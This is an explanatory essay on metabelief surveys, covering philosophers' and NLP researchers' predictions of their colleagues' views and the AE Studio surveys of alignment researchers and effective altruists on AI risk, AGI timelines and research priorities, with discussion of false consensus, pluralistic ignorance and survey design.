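# How well AI researchers judge their colleagues' views on AI risk

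## What is a metabelief survey, and why ask researchers about one another?

In mid-2022, for *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022), Michael, Holtzman and colleagues surveyed researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds and studies language software, including language models. They asked whether scaling up existing techniques would be enough to solve practically any important problem in the field. Of those who took a side, 17% agreed, but respondents guessed, on average, that 47% of their peers would. The researchers were asked about the risks of AI in the same way.

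A metabelief is a belief about what other people believe. Michael and colleagues call it a "sociological belief". In a metabelief survey, respondents give their own opinion in an own-view question and predict how their peers will answer in a meta-question. In the NLP survey, respondents agreed or disagreed with a statement and then estimated what share of active NLP authors would agree with it. The mean of those estimates is the average prediction, and its distance from the actual share measures how far respondents collectively misjudge their field's views.

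A metabelief survey provides the data to check researchers' guesses about their colleagues' views against what those colleagues said, even though nobody can yet say whether a researcher is right that AI will or won't cause a catastrophe this century. But if the people who answer differ from the field, an accurate guess about the field will look like a mistake.

### The philosophers' metasurvey

The NLP survey took its design from a survey of philosophers. In late 2009 David Bourget and David Chalmers invited all 1,972 regular faculty members of 99 leading philosophy departments to answer thirty questions about their views. The departments were mostly in English-speaking countries and leaned strongly toward analytic philosophy. The questions covered topics such as free will, the existence of God, and whether one ought to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five.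 A companion form, *The Philosophical Metasurvey* (2009), repeated each question and asked respondents to estimate what percentage of the target group would accept or lean toward each answer.

Bourget and Chalmers report the results in *What Do Philosophers Believe?* (2013). Of the 1,972 philosophers invited, 931 answered the main survey, which is a good response. Only 216 of them also guessed how their colleagues would answer, which is much more work. They badly underestimated how many colleagues would pick an answer such as "the question is too unclear", so Bourget and Chalmers dropped those answers and rescaled the rest to 100% before scoring the guesses.

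The mean absolute error, which is the average distance between an individual's guess and the actual share, was 14.79 percentage points. That is a moderate error, but on a yes-or-no question it could lead someone to mistake an even split for a fairly clear majority of about 65 to 35.

Philosophers misjudged which view was most popular among their colleagues on four of the thirty questions. They expected 67.7% to hold that aesthetic value is subjective, and 45.7% did. They also wrongly expected consequentialism to beat deontology in ethics, nominalism (the denial that abstract objects such as numbers exist) to beat Platonism, and invariantism to beat contextualism about what it takes to know something. The often-repeated count of four out of thirty is a poor guide to the size of the errors. Nominalism counts as a miss because the average prediction was 56.5% and the actual figure was 49.0%.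 The error on the trolley question was larger, with 70.5% expected to favor diverting the trolley and 89.9% doing so, but it isn't counted because philosophers still identified the leading view.

Respondents' more common mistake was overestimating how divided the profession was. On nineteen questions, the leading view had clearly more support than respondents predicted on average. Some of this may be caution, since respondents with no idea will guess near the middle and pull the average that way.

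A field's average prediction about itself can also be accurate when most of its members' predictions are wrong. On one question about moral motivation, the average prediction matched the actual figure of 54.0% because high and low guesses cancelled out, even though the typical philosopher missed by 12.1 points.

### From philosophy to AI

Katja Grace tried the idea on AI in 2016. Grace's research group, AI Impacts, was surveying about 1,600 authors from two machine learning conferences on when machines would be able to do various tasks and how much safety research matters. In a blog post of 12 May, *Metasurvey* (2016), Grace invited readers to fill in a second copy of the questionnaire with the median answers they expected from the researchers. Readers who wrote down their guesses before seeing the results would know whether the results should surprise them. Grace also cited the philosophers'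 errors and thought it would be good to know whether people who think about the future of AI were that wrong about the AI community.

The exercise seems to have produced little. Grace had said only that AI Impacts "might" publish the guesses, and neither Grace's *Some survey results!* (2017) nor the long results page, AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), reports any. Even if published, the guesses would have shown how well blog readers knew AI researchers, not how well the researchers knew one another.

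The main survey came closer to a meta-question when it asked researchers how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when machines would outperform people at every task. More than half chose "not much", although the forecasts varied a lot. "Not much" is hard to score because it isn't a number, but the result may be a sign that researchers overestimated how much their field agreed, which is the opposite of the philosophers' mistake.

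Later surveys asked experts themselves to predict their peers' answers, and found that they don't always misjudge each other and that their accuracy can depend on how the question is worded. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) asked 582 AI researchers when AI systems would have subjective experiences, and also what their group would say. The researchers tended to expect earlier forecasts from their peers than the peers gave, but they judged their group's timeline accurately when the question fixed a probability and asked for a year. In *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), experts forecast what proportion of citizens would believe that digital minds exist ten years after the first one was created. Those in AI research and policy predicted a median of 53.9% from their peers, and the actual median was 57.5%, a difference small enough to be due to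 chance.

### Two ways for a group to misjudge itself

Psychologists have two names for errors of this kind, and it is easy to run them together.

The false consensus effect takes its name from *The "False Consensus Effect"* (Ross, Greene and House, 1977). In the paper's first experiment, 320 Stanford undergraduates each read one of four short stories, 80 to a story. In one story, a man outside a supermarket asks whether you like shopping there, and you say honestly that you do. He then reveals that a crew has filmed you and asks you to sign a release so that the film can be used in a commercial. Each student estimated what percentage of their peers would sign, then said whether they would sign themselves. Students who would sign estimated 75.6% on average, and students who would refuse estimated 57.3%. Of the students who read this story, 66% said they would sign.

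The effect is the gap between the signers' estimate that 75.6% of people would sign and the refusers' estimate of 57.3%. People who hold a view or make a choice think it is more common than other people think it is. They can show the effect without believing they are in the majority. The refusers guessed that 42.7% would refuse, which is less than half but well above the signers' guess of 24.4%. Ross and colleagues give the example of someone who walks a tightrope between skyscrapers. That person knows few others would do it, and only has to think it a little less odd than the rest of us do. The effect also appeared when people made a real decision. When an experimenter asked 80 students to walk around campus for half an hour wearing a sandwich board, those who agreed thought 62.2% would agree, while those who refused thought 33.0% would.

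Pluralistic ignorance occurs when most members of a group hold a view but mistakenly believe that most other members do not. The review *A century of pluralistic ignorance* (2023) traces the idea to the psychologist Floyd Allport and gives an early case from his student Daniel Katz. Most of the White fraternity members Katz surveyed did not personally object to admitting racial minorities, but they believed that most fellow members did, and they kept voting for exclusion.

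Researchers test for false consensus by comparing the guesses of people who hold a view with the guesses of people who reject it. They test for pluralistic ignorance by comparing the whole group's average guess with the true figure. Many psychologists use the second term for any large shared error, even when the group correctly guesses which view the majority holds. The four Stanford stories allow both comparisons. The last column below averages the two groups' guesses, weighted by group size.

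| Choice | Students who would make it | Guess by those who would | Guess by those who would not | Average guess of all 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign the supermarket's release | 66% | 75.6% | 57.3% | 69% |
| Write a term paper alone, not in a group | 80% | 67.4% | 45.9% | 63% |
| Pay a speeding fine, not contest it | 46% | 71.8% | 51.7% | 61% |
| Vote to cut back the space program | 40% | 47.9% | 39.0% | 43% |

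False consensus appears in every row. In the supermarket story, the students shared hardly any error, since their average guess was only about three points too high. In the term paper story, both groups greatly underestimated how many students would work alone, and the average guess was 17 points too low. The speeding fine comes closest to pluralistic ignorance in the strict sense. A majority, 54%, would contest the fine, but even these students guessed on average that just under half of their peers would. The split was only 43 students to 37, so that majority may not be reliable.

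Much larger surveys find the same thing. *Americans experience a false social reality by underestimating popular climate policy support* (Sparkman, Geiger and Weber, 2022) surveyed 6,119 Americans. Between 66% and 80% supported major climate policies, but on average respondents estimated that support at only 37% to 43%. *Misperceptions of climate attitudes among farmers and the general public*, an Irish survey of 467 farmers and 1,200 other people, found both errors in the same respondents. Every group underestimated how worried the public was about the climate, and people who were more worried themselves thought others were more worried too.

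The distinction helps explain an odd result from the survey of philosophers. Bourget and Chalmers found that respondents underestimated the popularity of their own views by 2.52 points on average and overestimated that of opposing views by 1.37. This can be consistent with false consensus, even though it looks like the reverse. Most philosophers hold the leading view on most questions, and the community as a whole underestimated leading views. Philosophers will therefore tend to underestimate support for their own views, even if a view's supporters guess higher than its opponents do. Testing for false consensus requires comparing the estimates of supporters and opponents of the same view.

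### What a wrong metabelief can cost

Michael and colleagues give three examples of the harm from misjudging colleagues' views. An early-career researcher may avoid a topic they think is important because they expect the community not to value it and reviewers to reject the paper. Other researchers may spend pages defending a position they think is provocative when most readers already accept it. Researchers may also build an argument on a premise they think the field has settled. If it hasn't, the argument fails to persuade a large part of the audience, and over time the field can split into groups that reason from different assumptions.

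Bourget and Chalmers had a more general version of this worry. Every field has received wisdom, views that people can assert without argument but must argue to deny. Bourget and Chalmers think these are more likely to be the views that most people in the field think most of their colleagues hold than the views most of them actually hold. They imagine a philosopher who accepts the distinction between analytic truths (true by meaning alone) and synthetic ones, but leaves it out of an article it would have helped, only because she thinks her colleagues reject it. Their data make the story plausible, since philosophers expected an even split on that distinction, but about 71% of those who took a side accepted it.

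Researchers' views on AI risk are hard to judge partly because people hear only the opinions that researchers voice. By 2017 many people had the impression that concern about AI had become mainstream among researchers. Grace pointed out that people couldn't tell from voiced opinion alone whether they were hearing "a loud minority" or "the vocal tip of an opinion iceberg".

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published the *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The preamble says that it can be "difficult to voice concerns" about the most severe risks and that the statement is meant partly to "create common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures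 take them seriously. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it and also knows that the others know it. The announcement, *Statement on AI Extinction*, expressed the hope of moving the subject further into the "overton window", the range of opinions that a person can voice in public without being dismissed.

It is less certain whether better metabeliefs change what people do. *What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change* measured misperceptions of climate opinion in 11 countries, and the researchers then showed participants the real figures for their own country. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Pro-Climate Sentiments Are More Common Than You Think*, this did little to make people more willing to live sustainably, support climate policies or speak up. The result may not carry over to researchers, because deciding what reviewers will accept is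 different from deciding how to live. Still, it is a reason not to assume that publishing the real figures will fix the problem.

Another limit of a list of signatures is that it shows that eminent people are worried, but not what share of researchers agree with them or whether researchers had been underestimating that share. Finding that out requires asking people in the same field both what they believe and how many of their colleagues they think agree. The NLP survey had asked both questions about an AI catastrophe a year before the statement appeared.

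## How accurately did NLP researchers predict each other's views on AGI and its risks?

On average, respondents predicted that 37% of their peers would call it plausible that AI could cause a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war this century, and 36% did. Their predictions were about as accurate for two statements about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI with broadly human-level abilities. They were much less accurate in predicting views on scaling, benchmarks and interdisciplinary work.

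### How the survey worked

Michael and colleagues ran the survey in May and June 2022. Respondents read 32 statements in six groups and marked each one "agree", "weakly agree", "weakly disagree" or "disagree". They had no neutral option and were asked to pick a side even if they leaned only slightly, so the people who "agreed" include some whose answer was closer to "it depends, but probably yes". Respondents could also call a statement ill-posed, say that they knew too little, or decline to answer. On every statement, fewer than a fifth did so, and the percentages below exclude them.

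After each group of statements, respondents guessed what share of the field would agree, fully or weakly, with each one. They chose from five 20-point bands, from 0–20% to 80–100%. To calculate the average prediction, Michael and colleagues counted each guess as the midpoint of its band, so 20–40% became 30%.

Respondents guessed the views of "the field", defined as everyone who had co-authored at least two papers in the previous three years at the main venues of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the field's professional society. The survey team counted 6,323 such people. Of the 480 people who completed the survey, 327 were in this group, or about 5% of it, and all the results come from them. Of these, 58% lived in the United States, compared with 35% of ACL members. Academics and students made up 73%, and 37% had heard about the survey through Twitter, so they may differ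 from the field whose views they were guessing.

Michael and colleagues looked for issues that researchers argue about in public, especially ones where people seem to think they are in the minority or assume they are in the majority. So researchers may well judge each other's views more accurately on less contested issues.

### Accurate on catastrophe, inaccurate on scaling

The table shortens the statements and puts their key wording in quotation marks.

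| Statement | Average prediction | Actual agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding AGI's possible development, benefits and risks "should be a significant priority for NLP researchers" | 56% | 58% |
| Recent work on large machine learning models has produced "significant steps toward the development of AGI" | 57% | 57% |
| Automation of labor by AI "could plausibly lead to" economic and social change this century "on at least the scale of the Industrial Revolution" | 57% | 73% |
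| "It is plausible that decisions made by AI or machine learning systems" could, this century, bring about a catastrophe "at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war" | 37% | 36% |
| With the computing power and data that may exist this century, "scaled-up implementations of established existing techniques" will be enough to "practically solve any important real-world problem or application in NLP" | 47% | 17% |
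| The field "focuses too much on optimizing performance on benchmarks" | 65% | 88% |
| Researchers in NLP "should place greater priority on incorporating insights and methods from relevant domain sciences" | 53% | 82% |

The first four rows make up the survey's whole section on AGI and major risks. The average prediction was within two points of the actual result on three of these four statements, but on only seven of the survey's 32 statements overall. Across all 32, the average prediction missed by about 12 points.

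The result on catastrophe is more impressive than the results on AGI. If every respondent had chosen the middle band, the average prediction would have been 50%, which is close to the 57% and 58% for AGI but 14 points away from the 36% for catastrophe. Respondents must therefore have had some sense that a sizable minority held this view about catastrophe.

Michael and colleagues call AGI a known controversy, meaning that NLP researchers are divided and know they are. They conclude that an argument aimed at the whole field can't safely assume that AGI is coming soon or that the term is ill-defined, though each seems obvious to some people. Respondents had to use their own preferred definition of AGI because Michael and colleagues expected some people to object to any definition the survey supplied.

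Respondents did much worse at predicting views on revolutionary social change. On average, they expected 57% of their colleagues to find it plausible, but nearly three quarters did. Their average prediction for progress toward AGI was also 57%, so they may have seen social change as part of the argument about AGI and expected colleagues to split the same way. Anyone who expected this would have missed the 23% of respondents who found revolutionary change plausible but did not think AGI should be a priority for the field.

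Respondents made their largest error in the survey on scaling. On average, they expected slightly under half of their colleagues to agree with the statement, but 83% disagreed. They also underestimated the large majorities who wanted less emphasis on benchmarks (the standard tests that researchers use to compare systems) and more use of fields such as linguistics and cognitive science. On the question about interdisciplinary work, only 11% chose the correct band, which was the highest.

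These errors fit together. Respondents thought their field was more committed to scaling up models and chasing benchmark scores than it was. They also expected only 37% to say that some important problems will require strong inductive biases designed by experts, meaning assumptions built into a system before it learns from data. In fact 51% said so. (The published paper has 31% for this prediction at one point, but that is a misprint. The charts have 37%, which also fits the paper's statement that predictions for this and two similar views were 12 to 19 points too low.)

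Respondents made no comparable error about catastrophic risk. On average, they neither overestimated nor underestimated how worried their colleagues were.

### How an accurate average can hide poor guesses

High and low guesses can cancel out, as they did on the philosophers' question about moral motivation, so an average prediction of 37% doesn't mean that the typical researcher guessed about 37%. The table below uses invented numbers to show how far the average can be from a typical guess.

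| Band chosen | Counted as | Share of respondents (invented) | Distance from the actual 36% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | 10% | 30% | 26 points |
| 20–40% | 30% | 25% | 6 points |
| 40–60% | 50% | 30% | 14 points |
| 60–80% | 70% | 10% | 34 points |
| 80–100% | 90% | 5% | 54 points |

These guesses average 37%, one point too high. But only a quarter of the respondents chose the right band, and individual guesses were off by about 20 points on average.

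The average prediction for agreement that governments should regulate NLP systems was 35%, fairly close to the actual 41%. But 31% of respondents chose the lowest band, which was at least 21 points too low.

Individual errors were large across the survey as a whole. In the 2022 preprint, Michael and colleagues compare respondents by how confident they said they were in their guesses about their peers. Completely confident respondents had the highest mean absolute error, 20.9 points, and slightly confident respondents had the lowest, 18.5. The completely confident did worse even though they skipped more of the predictions, 11% against 5%. But only 15 people were completely confident, and their error differed significantly only from that of the slightly confident group, so it is safer to conclude that confidence was no sign of accuracy than that it made people less accurate.

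Part of the error comes from scoring each guess at the midpoint of its band. A respondent who picked the right band for all 32 statements would still be off by about 5 points on average. Someone who knew nothing about the field and chose 40–60% every time would have a mean absolute error of about 17 points, slightly better than the best of the confidence groups. The average of everyone's guesses does better than both, typically missing by 12 points. So the respondents did know something about their field, but this shows only when their guesses are pooled and some of the individual errors cancel. A single NLP researcher's impression was a very poor guide to colleagues' views on these questions.

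### What did "plausible" mean?

The catastrophe statement drew a lot of criticism from respondents. Some thought all-out nuclear war was far too extreme a comparison and said they would have agreed with something milder. Michael and colleagues infer from this that 36%, the share who agreed with the statement, is an underestimate of how many researchers are seriously concerned about harm from AI. Other respondents objected to the word "decisions". They argued that AI systems lack the agency to make decisions, because everything a system does can be traced to human choices about its training data, design, testing and use.

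Respondents also pictured different events. Some thought the statement was about AI starting a nuclear war and found that ridiculous, because they thought nobody would give an AI the "big red button". Others thought that a mistake by a system with only a minor warning role could be disastrous if countries were already close to war. In the post *Survey of NLP Researchers*, one of the survey's authors mentions a similar scenario in which a system fails in conditions unlike those it was trained on, leading to a weapons launch.

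The hardest word to interpret is "plausible". A commenter on that post pointed out that it could mean a chance of at least 1% to one reader and "not completely impossible" to another. The author accepted the criticism and explained that people who tried out early versions of the survey had pushed for wording that sounded controversial or open to debate. The news site IT-Online misquoted the statement as beginning "It is possible that". Among respondents who expected NLP research to do more good than harm in the future, 32% also agreed with the catastrophe statement, so some respondents clearly didn't read "plausible" as "likely", or at least weren't pessimistic overall.

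Michael and colleagues accept that the vague wording makes the 36% hard to interpret. They argue that the wording affects the predictions as much as the answers, so comparing the two still shows what researchers get wrong about each other.

This is right in some cases and wrong in others. Suppose that 20% of researchers think an AI catastrophe is likely and another 40% think it is possible but unlikely. Half of the researchers in each group read "plausible" as "likely", and half read it as "possible". All of the 20% will agree that a catastrophe is plausible, as will the half of the 40% who read the word as "possible", which makes 40% in total. Suppose also that everyone knows exactly what their colleagues believe but assumes that those colleagues read the word as they do. The half who read it as "likely" will predict 20% agreement and the other half will predict 60%, for an average of 40%.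 The ambiguity makes every guess wrong by 20 points, but the average is exactly right, as the defense requires.

The defense fails if people expect their colleagues to read the word differently than they do. If all these researchers take "plausible" to mean "possible" but assume that others will take it to mean "likely", 60% will agree and the average prediction will be 20%. That is a 40-point error, although nobody is wrong about what anyone believes. A prediction can also be accurate because a mistake about colleagues' beliefs cancels out a mistake about how they read the statement.

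The match between 37% and 36% is therefore good evidence that respondents, as a group, could predict how their colleagues would react to this sentence, but weaker evidence that they knew how probable their colleagues thought a catastrophe was. Michael and colleagues suggest treating the survey's answers partly as signaling, in which people show which camp they belong to or how far they depart from received wisdom. Researchers may have a good idea of how big each camp is without knowing what probability its members would give to a catastrophe.

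A survey can avoid much of this trouble by asking for probabilities of defined harms. The University of Queensland (2026) describes an expert survey that did this with five levels of harm, from minor to catastrophic. Catastrophic outcomes included more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. The experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk a more than 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes if nobody acts to reduce them over the next five years. If researchers predicted their peers' answers on a scale like that, accurate predictions would be much stronger evidence that they know one another's beliefs.

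### Are underestimated views more likely to be true?

*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes a method for using people's predictions about each other to work out which answer is correct. The method is to choose the "surprisingly popular" answer, which is the one that is more popular than people predicted.

Their example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, because they know it's a large, historic city in the state, and they expect almost everyone to agree. The minority who know that the capital is Harrisburg say no, but they also expect most people to say yes, because they can see why others would get it wrong. The average prediction for "yes" is therefore very high, and higher than the actual vote. "No", the correct answer, loses but gets more votes than predicted.

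To see why the rule works, suppose 90% of people would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital and 60% would if it weren't. People know both figures but aren't sure whether it is the capital, so they predict something in between. If it isn't, fewer people say yes than predicted, even though yes wins the vote either way. Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on 490 items, including state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks. It led to 21.3% fewer errors than following the majority.

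Applied to the NLP survey, the rule would favor the views that revolutionary social change is plausible and that scaling up existing techniques won't be enough. It would give almost no guidance on catastrophe, because agreement was only one percentage point away from the prediction.

Michael and colleagues mention the rule but decline to treat underestimated views as true. The rule works best on factual questions where a well-informed minority knows the answer. Many of the statements in their survey are about what researchers should do, and others are about a future that nobody has seen. Tests of the rule on forecasts have had positive but more mixed results. Prelec and colleagues also acknowledge that the rule can only find the answer best supported by the evidence people have, which may be incomplete or misleading. And when people don't know how many of their colleagues agree with a statement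 and guess close to 50%, any large majority will look surprisingly popular, so the rule mostly repeats the majority's opinion.

Later progress in AI is a good reason for caution about the scaling question in particular. By late 2026, AI systems had solved famous open problems in mathematics and could often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. This seems to favor the 17% over the 83%, but developers had also added new techniques, so the statement about existing ones remains unsettled. The same progress makes change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution more plausible, but it has not happened yet.

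## Do people who work on AI safety predict their own colleagues any better?

There is little evidence that they do. AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* (May 2024) reports a survey of about 125 alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend. They gave their own views and estimated those of their community. They knew which kinds of research their colleagues found promising, but wrongly thought that most of them expected AGI within five years. NLP researchers' average predictions of their colleagues' views on AGI had been nearly exact, though the questions were different.

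AE Studio is a for-profit company that does its own alignment research. It also surveyed about 250 effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, on causes from global poverty to AI risk. It found nearly all the respondents by posting on LessWrong and the EA Forum, two forums these communities use. Its call for alignment researchers, *Survey for alignment researchers!*, promised a $40 donation to an AI safety organization for each one who took part.

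### What alignment researchers got wrong

Respondents rated each statement twice on a five-point scale, first as "I think X" and later as "I think the community believes X".

Respondents predicted their colleagues' views best on research directions. They were most enthusiastic about evaluations, which test what AI systems can and will do, and interpretability, which studies what happens inside them. They were less enthusiastic about practical methods of controlling how models behave, less still about plans to have AI systems solve the alignment problem themselves, and least about theoretical work. They correctly expected the community to have roughly these priorities. This was fairly easy, because people in a small field can see what their colleagues work on. Respondents did worse at predicting what colleagues think about questions that don't show up in their work, because those views are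 harder to see.

| Subject | What respondents thought | What they expected the community to think |
|---|---|---|
| AGI within five years | Most did not expect it | That it was coming |
| "Advancing AI capabilities and doing alignment research are mutually exclusive goals" | Most disagreed | That the goals conflict |
| Making significant progress on alignment before AGI arrives | Hopeful, or at least not pessimistic | Pessimistic |
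| Making alignment a more multidisciplinary field | More than 55% agreed | Lukewarm |

The mistake about timelines could affect what people work on. Most of the field did not expect AGI by 2029, but a researcher who thinks the whole field expects it by then has a reason to favor projects that produce results quickly.

The mistake about capabilities is easier to understand, because more than 60% of the alignment researchers supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development. Anyone who knew this might assume they also opposed alignment research that could make AI more capable. Most did not, and AE Studio suggests this is because they think capabilities are advancing so fast that their own work would add little. Two respondents complained that these questions were unclear, so some of the disagreement may be about wording.

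### One answer for a whole community

AE Studio's format makes it hard to tell how large these errors were. Respondents to the NLP survey estimated what share of the field would agree, which has a right answer. AE Studio asked each respondent to sum up a whole community with one point on a scale, then compared the spread of those summaries with the spread of respondents' own opinions.

Suppose that 60% of a community somewhat disagree with a statement and 40% somewhat agree. A respondent who knows this but has to choose one answer could reasonably pick "somewhat disagree", the majority view. If everyone does this, the chart of predictions will have one bar and the chart of opinions will have two. The average prediction will be 2.0 on the five-point scale, and the average opinion will be 2.8. A statistical test would show a large misprediction, even though every respondent knew the true split.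 Another perfectly informed respondent might instead choose the neutral option because it is closest to the average opinion.

Matching charts can hide individual errors, just as an accurate average can. In an evenly split community, the two charts will look identical if half the members think everyone agrees and the other half think everyone disagrees.

This problem affects some of AE Studio's results less than others. If most people in a field don't expect AGI within five years, "the community expects it" is a bad summary by any reasonable standard, so the error about timelines is probably real. The error about whether capabilities and alignment conflict is probably real too, for the same reason. The result on multidisciplinary work is much weaker, because "neutral" may be a fair description of a group in which a little over half agree and the rest are neutral or opposed.

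AE Studio reports that effective altruists overestimated how much their community values high intelligence by a factor of about 2.5, but this may be largely due to the question format. The survey asked people to name the single quality that makes someone most effective. If intelligence was the most popular answer with, say, 30% of the vote, every perfectly informed respondent would have named it as the community's answer. The predicted share would then have been 100%, more than three times the true figure.

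AE Studio's description of its results on longtermism, the view that people should give great weight to the far future, has the same problem. It reports that about 25% of effective altruists approved of their movement's shift toward longtermist causes, but that they predicted more than 40% would. (In a later comment, AE Studio put the share who approved nearer 30%.) The form didn't let respondents predict a percentage, so the 40% can only be the share who said that the community as a whole approved. If that share isn't much above 40%, most respondents did not mistakenly say that the community approved.

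AE Studio acknowledges part of the problem and suggests that a future survey could let people predict the full spread of answers, which would remove the doubt about what a one-point summary means.

### Did effective altruists misjudge their movement?

AE Studio's most disputed result is about AI risk as a cause. On a scale from 1 ("very unpromising") to 5 ("very promising"), effective altruists rated AI risk 3.84 on average but predicted that their community would rate it 4.43. They expected AI risk and other threats to humanity's survival to rank highest, but they themselves gave the highest ratings to global health and development, animal welfare, and work on choosing causes and giving effectively.

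The format explains only a little of this gap. If everyone had known that the true average was 3.84 and chosen the nearest whole number, the average prediction would have been 4.00, which accounts for 0.16 of the 0.59 points. The rest looks like a real difference between what respondents expected and how the others answered.

But the respondents may not have been typical of the movement. A member of the team behind the EA Survey, a much larger survey of effective altruists, commented on the EA Forum version of AE Studio's post that the result was overstated. In the EA Survey's 2020 data, global poverty came only slightly ahead of AI risk, and animal welfare was well behind both. More engaged members cared more about AI. AI risk and biosecurity came first both among the more than 500 respondents who worked for effective altruist organizations and among the 800 who worked directly on a cause.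 If this is right, the people who told AE Studio that their community put AI risk at the top knew the movement well, and only looked wrong because AE Studio compared their answers with an unusual sample.

AE Studio replied that the EA Survey had drawn on a wider group, including hundreds of people who gave money or were still choosing a cause. AE Studio's own respondents had to spend more than five hours a week working on a particular cause. The two surveys had also asked different questions, one about whether causes were promising and the other about their priority for funding, and a person can call every cause promising but can't give them all top priority.

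The first part of this reply doesn't help much. If AE Studio's respondents were unusually committed, the EA Survey's data suggest that they should have rated AI risk higher, not lower. The second part is more plausible. The EA Survey's team agreed that the wording might explain some of the difference, because "promising" can suggest a young cause with room to grow. But they pointed out that this explanation hardly fits global poverty, one of the movement's oldest and largest causes. In a reply on LessWrong, AE Studio added that people's views on AI risk did not differ significantly by years in the movement, though it granted that years are an imperfect measure of involvement.

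The two sides did agree that a significant minority thinks the movement has gone too far toward AI and longtermism. AE Studio also changed its headline from saying that effective altruists had "lukewarm views about longtermism" to saying that they "are not collectively aligned" about it.

The objection looks stronger than the reply, partly because of how AE Studio designed the survey. AE Studio intended it for effective altruists who did not do technical alignment work, but asked them what "the EA community as a whole" believed. That community includes alignment researchers, who presumably rate AI risk highly.

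The donations also suggest that the sample was unusual. AE Studio let respondents choose where their $40 went, and 81 of the 164 donations from the effective altruists' survey went to animal charities or an animal welfare fund. The Long Term Future Fund got 17. This is surprising because the EA Survey found that effective altruists ranked animal welfare well behind AI risk, though the charities on offer may have affected the result.

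AE Studio observed that its respondents' predictions were closer to the EA Survey's 2020 results than their own views were. It presented this as a check on its findings, but the same pattern would also appear if the respondents had judged the movement correctly.

Similar doubts apply to the alignment researchers. Only about 40% had been in the field for two years or more. AI Safety Camp, which was publicly asking for money at the time, received 37 of the 93 donations. One person who heard about the survey through the camp said they answered mainly for the $40 and weren't sure they counted as an alignment researcher. The same person checked the data and reported that about 55% of respondents who had published a paper supported a pause, compared with about 75% of those who hadn't. AE Studio replied that about 80% of the sample had funding for their work, about 75% had done it for more than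 a year, and only seven of 124 said they were involved with the camp.

Most of the sample were working researchers, but many of them were new. When they judged "the community", they may have been thinking of better-known people who expected AGI sooner. If so, their error about timelines may be smaller than it looks.

### How forum readers guessed the odds of catastrophe

AE Studio did not ask its alignment researchers to predict how likely their colleagues thought a catastrophe was. An informal exercise in 2021 came closer to doing this, but the people guessing were forum readers, who may not have been researchers.

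That May, Rob Bensinger sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term AI issues, and 44 replied. Bensinger worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose staff are unusually pessimistic about AI. The recipients included his colleagues there and people at OpenAI, DeepMind and the funder Open Philanthropy. He asked for the probability that the future will be drastically worse than it could have been, first because humanity did too little technical safety research, and then because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. Before publishing the results, he invited EA Forum readers to guess them.

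The readers guessed too low. Three of them guessed the average answer to the first question, at 14%, 18% and about 20%, but it was actually 30%. Two also guessed the median, at 6% and 10%, when it was 20%. The reader who guessed an average of about 20% expected the same for the second question, where the average was 40% and the median 30%.

The reader with the lowest guesses based them on separate estimates for each group, expecting an average of 40% from MIRI's staff and 7% from everyone else on the first question. MIRI's staff gave 70%, and the other respondents who named an employer gave about 19%. The reader correctly expected MIRI's staff to be more worried, but badly underestimated how worried both groups were.

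Bensinger had made the opposite mistake in 2017, predicting that at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organizations would put the chance of roughly the first outcome above 10%. In the survey, 11 of the 19 researchers from those organizations (58%) did.

It is hard to say how wrong any of these guesses were about the field. The answers ran from about 2% to 98%, so the average depended heavily on who replied, and Bensinger warned that people's views might have affected whether they did. A similar survey in 2020 found a median of 10% and an average of 23% for an existential catastrophe due to AI, even though its question was broader and included deliberate misuse. That median is exactly what one reader had guessed for Bensinger's survey. Only one of the 43 people who named an employer in the 2020 survey worked at MIRI, compared with five of 27 in Bensinger's.

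### What safety researchers said in 2026

The newer surveys described here asked people only for their own views. In February 2026, the organizers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the field, surveyed attendees, 59 of whom agreed to have their answers published. The median respondent gave AGI a 50% chance of existing by 2033. Only 22% put the 50% date at 2030 or earlier, and 73% at 2035 or earlier. The median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%.

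In 2024, most of AE Studio's alignment researchers did not expect AGI before about 2029. Two years later, most of the leaders still gave AGI less than a 50% chance of arriving within five years, so these answers do not show a dramatic shift. Anyone who assumed that the field expected AGI within five years would have been wrong about both groups.

The comparison is rough because the groups were different and the leaders had a demanding definition of AGI. It had to be able to do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people. Several respondents said they expected AI to be able to do computer work sooner. The leaders also answered before most of 2026's advances in AI.

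On average, respondents leaned slightly against directing more effort toward preventing a takeover by misaligned AI, which has long been a central worry of the field. The organizers expected this to surprise readers. One critic was not surprised, because the question was about where to direct effort on the margin, and people who wanted more for neglected problems may have felt they had to take it from somewhere. The critic also estimated that the guests represented only about 30% of thinking on existential risk and AI safety, and objected to presenting their answers as a consensus of the field's leaders. The organizers replied that the guests held a wide range of views.

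Compassion Aligned Machine Learning (CaML), a group that wants AI systems to show compassion for all sentient beings, began polling in 2026 partly because of confusion about what the field thinks. CaML explained in *Community polls on alignment controversies* that people it had talked to often had "wildly different perceptions of the balance of opinions". They could not all have been right, but CaML did not ask them for predictions it could score.

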